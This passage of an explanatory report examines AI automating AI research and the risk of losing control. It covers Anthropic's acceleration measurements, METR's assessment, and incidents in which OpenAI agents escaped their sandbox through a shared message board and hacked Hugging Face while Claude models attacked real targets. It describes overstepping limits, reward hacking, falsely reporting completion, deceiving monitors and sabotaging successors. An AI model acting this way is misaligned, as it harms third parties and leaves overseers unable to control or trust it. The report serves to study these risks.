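This arithmetic doesn't prove that people would lose control. Nobody at a large company reads everything their colleagues write, and much of the trillion tokens would be drafts and working notes. Reviewers could concentrate on the code, training data and test results that shape the next model. They could also check a random sample of the agents' tasks. If 1% of tasks contained a certain fault, a sample of 500 would include at least one example more than 99% of the time. But sampling works badly for rare faults. People who read 0.01% of the output would almost certainly miss a harmful change that an agent made only once, unless something pointed them to it.

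Because of this gap, people would need other AI systems to do most of the reading. Those systems would have to condense the agents' output about 10,000-fold or pick out the few cases that deserve a person's attention. Lermen expects the task to grow. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, and if the number of agents grew at that rate while the number of readers stayed the same, the ratio would pass one million by September 2030. Human control would then depend on AI overseers whose work people could check only by reading a tiny part of the agents' original output.

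### Fewer chances to notice a fault

People find many faults while doing something else. A researcher who wonders why a training run was slow may discover that some of the data was wrong. Once agents run the experiments, people stop making these accidental discoveries, and later they lose the skill to make them. Someone who has not trained a model for two years is a poor judge of whether an agent has trained one well, and a newcomer may never learn to judge this.

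*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) compares the people in such a laboratory to a funding body that judges the results of a research grant. A funding body can reject a bad report, but it seldom sees the research being done. Bowkis and Buhl work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

Reviewers may also stop looking carefully. Lermen points to older research on automation, in which people double-checked a machine less once its first few results had proved correct. False alarms make this worse. If the 10,000 agents completed 100,000 tasks a day and a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them, reviewers would get 1,000 false alarms a day and might well dismiss a real alarm. Even if they recognised it, they would not know from the alarm what had caused the problem or how to fix it.

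Careful reviewers would have trouble too. When developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, the errors that remain tend to be the ones people overlook. Agents also make mistakes that no human researcher would, such as giving a test a name that reveals its purpose to the model taking it. Bowkis and colleagues cite companies' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of attempts. These cases are still fairly easy to catch, but that may change as the tasks become harder to check.

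AI monitors could do some of this work. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December 2026 report for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

### Whether safety research would keep pace

Capability research suits automation because its results are easy to score. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the best models solved about 20% in 2024 and more than 85% by early 2026. Lermen argues that a model cannot fake a high score on such a test because it has to solve the problems.

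A model can look safer in a test than it is, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned this in about 1% of transcripts, but measurements of its internal activity suggested that it had recognised the test in about 29%. Developers most want to know whether a powerful model would do serious damage if given the chance, but they can't safely test this directly. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal. Some questions have no score, such as what a system should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting orders.

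Chan and colleagues hope that AI will also speed up safety research, and there is good evidence that it can. The nine agents at Anthropic had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than the weak one, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But The Decoder reports that the gains disappeared in production.

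In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the idea more broadly, on ten known faults including deception, flattery and giving in to requests designed to get round a model's safety training. Their agents reduced all ten, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

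The contest was not quite fair, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while each AI score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also found the agents cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs they monitored, and could exclude only what they detected. More importantly, people had chosen the faults and the benchmarks beforehand. The choice of benchmarks mattered a great deal, because when agents optimised for just one, the improvement did not carry over to others.

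These results weaken the claim that alignment research is hard to automate, but mainly for faults that people already know how to measure. The remaining work could still limit how fast alignment research moves. Suppose AI could instantly do nine tenths of capability research but only half of alignment research, because people had to judge what the other results meant. Capability research would run ten times as fast and alignment research only twice as fast, so safety would fall behind. Nobody has measured how much of each AI could actually do.

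### How a fault reaches the next model

A laboratory that could not keep up might use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, an AI agent and its human colleagues study the agent's successor and estimate the probability that the successor is secretly pursuing aims of its own. If that probability is low enough, the successor joins the laboratory and helps to assess the next model.

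Each assessment in this chain relies on the ones before it. If each had a 95% chance of being right, and their errors were independent, the chance that ten in a row were right would be about 60%. An agent making a later assessment might catch an earlier mistake, but it might also repeat the mistake, since the agents share much of their training.

Shared mistakes are especially dangerous when people combine evidence from several studies. Suppose ten studies each have an even chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors were independent, all ten would clear it about once in a thousand times. If all ten rested on the same false assumption, they could all clear it about half the time. Bowkis and colleagues stress that this can happen even if every study is sound by its own standards and no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

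A fault can also spread through the research itself. If an agent designs a flawed measure of honesty, developers may train every later model to do well on it. A misaligned agent might also shape its successor deliberately, which Chan and colleagues call "poisoning" its development. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) offers some related evidence. Models that researchers had given misaligned values carried a misaligned aim into later work sessions in 18% of runs, though the study did not test whether they could pass it to a new model.

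Science usually corrects its mistakes over time. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until later experiments and theory showed they were wrong. A mistaken safety assessment may be harder to correct, because it could lead people to deploy a misaligned system before anyone noticed the error, and that system could resist correction.

Faster progress also leaves less time to correct problems. Lermen assumes that AI systems' ability to do research grows exponentially, which corresponds to an r of exactly 1 in Chan and colleagues' model. How dangerous this growth is depends on its speed.

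A study of a new model's behaviour might take two months. At today's pace, with software quality doubling every 4.5 months, software would be about 1.4 times as good by the end of the study. If progress were ten times as fast, it would be about 22 times as good, and the findings might no longer apply. If the company kept the same interval between models, each would be a larger jump from the last. Releasing models more often would make the jumps smaller but leave less time to study each one. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the plan depends on small jumps, because an agent may be unable to judge a successor far more capable than itself.

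People outside the company would also have less time. AI might design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but Chan and colleagues note that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one by one. But AI could become superhuman in a few fields well before the rest, which would give society longer to prepare.

### Would an AI avoid improving itself?

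Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, doubts that a capable AI would build a better successor. People fear advanced AI because it might have different aims and the power to pursue them, and an AI would have the same reason to fear its successor. Salib, a law professor, uses words like "fear" and "want" as shorthand for how such a system would act.

Salib imagines an AI whose developers rewarded it for making paper clips. In training it learned to value bending metal, because bending usually earned the reward. It now considers training a more capable clip-maker with the same reward. The new system might discover that casting clips is faster and learn to value casting instead. The developers would call that an improvement, but the new system would compete with the first for metal. The first system can't simply copy its own aim into the new one, because the aim is spread over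 billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

The outcome depends on the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: recognising this danger, improving themselves, and aligning a successor with their own aims. In three of the six possible orders Salib considers, the AI improves itself without a pause, because it can align its successors before it has any reason to stop. In the other three it pauses, either at the start or once it recognises the danger. Salib thinks recognising the danger is easiest, because most people can follow the argument, and alignment is hardest, because nobody has solved it. If so, an AI would refuse to improve itself until it had solved alignment, and progress would level off at around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

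That is a large condition, because companies decide whether to build the next model, and an agent that carries out research instructions without lasting aims of its own has no reason to refuse. Salib concedes that people could push AI beyond human ability themselves, including by running millions of human-level systems together or by using AI tools that have no awareness of their own goals. AI companies now plan something close to this, so the argument applies mainly to an AI that acts on its own initiative.

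Such an AI might also find improvements that don't change its aims, such as faster chips or more copies of itself. Salib replies that copies could become rivals, since a copy that values the metal *it* bends would compete with the original, and that a large increase in speed might change how a system behaves. This reply is reasonable for permanent copies but weaker for copies the system deletes after each task.

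A pause might still end badly for people, because an AI that learned to align successors with its own aims could resume improving itself while those aims were still wrong. Salib hopes that people would solve alignment first, while AI was no more capable than they were. He also suggests that AI systems might secretly sabotage human research to keep more capable rivals from being built. That might avert something worse, but people would no longer be able to direct their own systems reliably, which is loss of control under the EU's definition.

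Salib's argument suggests that deliberate poisoning would be harder, because a misaligned system could not be sure that its successor would inherit its aims. But refusing to help build the successor might not preserve those aims either, since the company would probably replace the system anyway. An uncertain influence on the successor could be better than none. A flawed benchmark or a shared false assumption can also pass from one generation to the next without deliberate sabotage.

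### When reverting, retraining and pausing stop working

If a model turns out badly today, its developer can revert to an earlier one, retrain it or pause its use. Lermen warns that it isn't clear that any of these options would still be available against a misaligned system far more capable than people. Each depends on different conditions, so they would probably fail at different points.

Reverting requires an earlier model that people have good reason to trust. It becomes unreliable once a fault has passed unnoticed through several generations, because nobody knows how far back to go. Retraining requires people who understand what went wrong, and data and tests that the fault has not affected. It stops working when only AI systems understand the training process and those systems may share the fault. A company could reach this stage while still being able to switch off all its computers.

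Pausing would still work then, because the company can stop the system without understanding the fault. If the system could block a shutdown or keep running on computers the company cannot reach, pausing would fail and the company would have lost control. The agents in the Hugging Face incident showed that AI systems can already get outside their intended environment, though a lasting escape would require much more.

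A pause could also fail much earlier for ordinary reasons. Managers might see only reassuring summaries, or fear that a competitor would overtake them. It may also be unclear who is supposed to decide on a pause. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that the public record includes a role that can approve a model for temporary internal use before an audit is complete, but no role responsible for withdrawing it.

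## Anthropic in 2026: measuring how far AI speeds up AI research

During 2026, Anthropic published several measurements of how much of its own research AI was doing. It also let METR, an evaluation organisation, study unreleased internal data. Most of Anthropic's own figures show how much work AI does, which is easier to measure than how much it speeds up research. But a company can hand a lot of work to AI without making faster progress.

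### What Anthropic counted between June and September

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), reports that by May 2026 AI was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, meaning approved and added to its working software. Before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, that share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, but theirs includes scripts and experimental code.

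The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much faster code is being produced. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If the engineer now writes 20 and AI writes 80, AI's share is 80% and the total hasn't changed. If the engineer still writes 100 and AI adds 400, AI's share is also 80%, but the total is five times as large.

Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate from this figure how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become, and discussion of his estimate raised another problem. If coding once took half of a researcher's time and every project needs a fixed mix of coding and other work, even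 instant coding would only double the number of projects and the amount of code. An eightfold rise would then have to include code that nobody would have written before.

Some of that code is useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic did not gain four years of research progress, because it would probably never have spent four years of an engineer's time on those errors.

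The fourfold productivity gain in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate comes from a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026. The figure is at least about output, but it depends on people guessing how much they would have done without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

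Chan and colleagues report that the share of work AI did with only broad human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August. This share measures independence, which matters a great deal for control, but it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. An agent can work independently but slowly, or on tasks that weren't delaying anything. If the 26% had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, and nothing else changed, research would run about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, because people have to check the results.

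Two of Anthropic's tests come closer to measuring what AI adds to research. In one, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so a 52-fold gain shouldn't be expected in real training. The comparison between models is still fair because they all had the same task.

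The other test concerns research judgement, which may be among the last skills AI learns. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the person or the model had chosen better. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

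### METR's assessment of November 5

Unlike these figures, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the pace of AI progress as a whole. METR kept the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time researchers at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. The researchers interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that they saw results for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models.

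METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports METR's disclosure that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed that person's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Such tasks have a clear goal and a way to tell whether the model has reached it. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

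| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period | Months of earlier progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) | 24 (16 to 36) |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 (18 to 34) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Index with all developers' models included | 1.4 | 17 |

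The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the main estimate. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is not real, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also becoming saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that further improvement barely registers. This would tend to hide an acceleration, not create the appearance of one.

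Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from released models alone fit a single jump when Mythos arrived and an otherwise unchanged rate. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of internal models rule that out. Those scores raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Some well-informed people had expected much less, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

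#### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025. If the pace has exactly doubled and the causes simply add up, an 80% share means AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate.

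AI achieved this while people still did the most important work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training entirely on its own, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon.

#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that this material could help other developers move faster.

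That is a believable reason, since a list of which methods worked would be valuable to a competitor. But the redactions leave outsiders dependent on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting at a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it.

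The redactions matter most for judging future progress. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but readers cannot see the evidence that persuaded METR. Much economic theory depends on whether such a bottleneck exists, as the two conflicting answers on compute showed.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

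A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change inside the company. Cotra (2026) estimates the size of that change in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Models improve through better software and through more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If total progress has doubled to four units a year while compute still contributes one, software must now contribute three, so it is improving three times as fast as before. If software had originally contributed two thirds of the progress, it would now be improving 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

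Better software requires both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in which case quadrupling labour alone doubles the pace. For the pace to have risen two to three times, labour must therefore have increased by the square of that, or four to nine times. Researchers have also been using up the easy ideas faster for months, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times, equivalent to every researcher at Anthropic working ten times as fast.

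Anthropic staff informally put the gain at about twelve times with the newest internal models. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong, because both numbers are uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research costs would replace the square with a cube, giving a range of 8 to 27 before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. The twelvefold figure relies on the same kind of guesswork as the March poll.

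Cotra considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. If the acceleration compounds, the simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. It compounds only if the returns to research effort are above 1, which a single doubling cannot establish.

### How Anthropic came to meet its own threshold

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a capability threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet it. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to observe, or expect, two years' worth of progress at the old pace in one year.

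The doubling counts only if AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and if continuing the trend would probably bring more acceleration. Anthropic has to compare its progress both with what it would have expected without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it ever made without such help. METR's baseline was the pace over a fixed period of 19 months. If Anthropic's fastest stretch was quicker than that, a doubling by METR's measure would be less than a doubling by Anthropic's.

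In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR saw the private version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. Anthropic's wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the number was so close to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

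The next changes came in documents for investors, where Anthropic had to describe its risks because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. On October 26 it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment four days later that Anthropic had already crossed it.

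On November 10, Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Zinner reports that Anthropic said in the filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment is about a single model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

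It makes sense to let expectations count because a benchmark score appears only after the research behind the model is finished, so a company that waited for proof in the scores would always act late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when, and its forecasts were among the material it had removed from METR's assessment. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Once Anthropic meets the threshold, the policy mostly requires closer monitoring, security and reporting.

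### Whether to continue

In Anthropic's own account of these trends, Favaro and Clark write that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. They would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, a call that Scientific American reported at the time. Anthropic nevertheless continues its work, arguing that if a careful company stopped alone, a less careful one would take the lead and the world would gain little time to think.

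Anthropic proposes a coordinated slowdown. Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. This is harder than arms control because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and uses equipment with many ordinary purposes. The agreement would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if such a system existed and the other leading developers did the same.

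According to Clark, about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and chief scientists and cofounders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The weakness of the argument about competitors is that every leading company can make it about the others. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to believe it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as a business plan built on recursive self-improvement, in which the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. The argument may still be right, since a pause by one company might achieve little. That leaves the preparation for a joint slowdown as the part outsiders can hold Anthropic to, and in June it consisted mainly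 of planned research and discussions. Mowshowitz also wants Congress to demand the unredacted evidence.

Some also dispute whether "self-improvement" is the right name for what Anthropic has measured, because people still choose the problems, decide which results to trust and approve the changes. On this view, the company has very good tools, and its figures describe engineers who use them heavily. Favaro and Clark reply that sudden great ideas are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. They argue that even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, each person could direct far more work than before.

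That reply is convincing about productivity but less so about recursive self-improvement. A tool that makes everyone three times as productive gives a large gain once. For the gain to compound, each better model must add more than the last. Anthropic has already found that this can fail at human review, which became the bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

### Measurements that would reveal a self-sustaining loop

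METR's estimate compares one period with another, so it can't distinguish well between a one-time speedup and continuing acceleration. A company that doubled its pace at the start of the year and stayed there would have the same yearly average as one that rose steadily from its old pace to triple speed, but only the second would still be accelerating. It would be more informative to know the pace for each successive model and the staff and compute that went into it, because a self-sustaining loop has to speed up without faster growth in those outside inputs.

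If Cotra is right, even research progress that stayed at twice its earlier pace would be some evidence of a strengthening feedback loop. Ideas get harder to find, and the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution must keep rising to maintain the new pace.

Cunningham and colleagues' test measures that contribution directly, and requires each additional point on the capabilities index to raise research effort by about 15%. Staff reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview in March and informally reported about twelvefold with later internal models. Since 1.15^8 is about 3, this threefold rise from the first report to the second would pass the test if the models were no more than about eight points apart. If labour is only half of research effort, as Cotra assumes, effort rose about 1.7-fold and the limit is about four points. The published figures do not include the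 distance between the models, and the two reports may not have asked the same question.

A company could get better data than staff estimates by randomly assigning similar research tasks to people with the newest model, last year's model or no model, and comparing how long they take. This would be expensive, and short tasks would miss AI's effects on projects that last months, but the company would observe how long the work takes with and without AI instead of guessing.

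Records of how researchers spend their time would help locate bottlenecks. If hours move from writing code to reviewing it and the pace of research stays flat, people have become the bottleneck. If review time also falls and the pace rises, either AI has taken over the checking or nobody is doing it properly. Counting the faults found later could help show which. The time between one model and its successor also matters because, according to Ord's argument, it determines how far an acceleration can go.

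People could also stay in control of a strong loop if safety research sped up with it. Measuring that requires knowing how a company divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had planned to check this division at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

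## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

OpenAI lost track of AI agents that it was testing. It had given about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tasks and meant them to work alone, without internet access. Instead, they set up a shared message board and got online. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, over six days in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Those numbers come from an outside review by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

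### From a note to a break-in

The events leading up to the incident began two months earlier. On May 12, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. The note was in an internal service that agents used to install software. Other agents started using the service as a message board, and by May 26 one had found a way to reach the internet through it. Agents then shared such methods on the board.

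An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. On July 4 the agents' heavy activity brought the service down, but the managers who handled the outage did not know about the board or did not grasp its importance. The security team closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. OpenAI then resumed its tests, and by July 8 the agents had a new board and were online again.

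Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The model was being tested on ExploitGym, which asks agents to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off some of the protections used on its public models to measure the most the models could do. On July 10 an agent found login details for Hugging Face that people had left exposed online. Over the next few days the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data and more login details. From July 13 to 19 they also moved through OpenAI's own network, eventually gaining full administrator access to a research cluster.

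### Who noticed, and what OpenAI did

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's alarm went off only on July 19, eleven days after the agents had got back online. Its investigators connected the two events the next day, and OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21. In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems and was already containing the damage when the two companies made contact.

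The known harm was small compared with the access the agents had gained. They also used four accounts on four other services, but OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI.

OpenAI locked away the research model and paused some training of models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires AI monitors to read the written reasoning of its more capable models during tests like these. Staff who receive the most serious alerts should stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

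OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the earlier version might have done worse. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers to look only at July 7 to 13. That period excludes the missed warnings in May and most of the week in which agents moved through OpenAI's own network, which are some of the most important parts for judging how much control OpenAI had lost.

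### Why the agents kept going

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI first thought the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. By August it had found that most of the agents already had the answers. These agents had read online that the test also checks how an agent reached its answer, and they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

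Training may have encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common during one training run that contributed to the model. The training had rewarded some of the cheating. This is misalignment caused by rewarding a poor proxy, in this case a high score.

The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Testing that agent alone would have shown its hesitation, but not how easily another agent's message could overcome it. Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

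### Was it loss of control?

The incident fits the EU's wording because OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents, although it could still shut them down and did so once it understood what was happening. The incident probably doesn't count under the narrower reading that Stix and colleagues prefer. It spread across several companies, unlike the database deletion, but there is no sign of a significant effect on the European market.

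The incident does not fit the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people had a clear path to regaining control. Hugging Face removed the agents from its systems, while OpenAI stopped the tests and restricted access to the model. OpenAI's account mentions no agent that copied its own model elsewhere or resisted a shutdown. Regaining control was fairly easy once people knew they had lost it, but the first attempt, in early July, failed because OpenAI repaired a broken service without realising that it also had to deal with the agents.

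The known damage almost certainly falls far below $1.4 billion, which makes the incident a Deviation, the mildest degree on Stix and colleagues' scale. But damage is a poor measure of how much control OpenAI had lost. The agents had administrator access at two companies and used it to try to pass a test. They could have done far more damage with the same access and a destructive aim.

Carlucci and colleagues' definition describes the incident better because it stresses acting in time. OpenAI had the means to halt the agents but did not do so in time to protect Hugging Face. The incident also combines the active and passive kinds of loss of control that Barrett and colleagues distinguish. The agents got round their restrictions and, as Chan and colleagues note, tried to tamper with the records of their work. But people had also missed warnings and left the tests without the monitoring they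 used elsewhere.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and in Britain

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

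In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had apparently mistaken their targets for part of a simulation. Anthropic was encouraged that its newest model had stopped after recognising that a target was real.

Anthropic revised that view in September, after finding a fourth incident and running experiments on the first three. Its researchers restarted the models at various points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers strengthened the evidence that its targets were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The model that had stopped in the original incident continued its attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped by chance. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets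 evidence in whatever way lets it continue. But each agent had worked alone and stayed on its assigned task, unlike OpenAI's agents.

Biased reasoning is a problem for monitoring too. One set of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. OpenAI's new safeguards depend heavily on monitors of this kind.

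The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert, three days after the behaviour began, and found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped.

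*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) later recreated AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies, which makes it hard to blame the problem on one developer's training.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps. Mills relied on unnamed sources, who said that most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm and that some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

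The total is less informative than it sounds because it depends on how many tests are run. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of the tests that it could not complete without escaping. At that rate, a million such tests would produce 15,000 incidents. Anthropic also searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no case as serious as the four it had already identified. Minor violations therefore seem to be common and serious ones rare. But OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, still considered the Hugging Face incident the most severe.

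### A cyberattack that nobody ordered

Nobody intended to harm Hugging Face, so the incident was not misuse, although OpenAI had told the agents to attack software and had made them less likely to refuse. In ordinary misuse, a person chooses the victim and the model supplies the skill, but here the agents moved on to a real target after people had given them a harmless one. The skill was the same in both cases, so a test of how much a model could help a hacker also provides some evidence of the damage it could do on its own.

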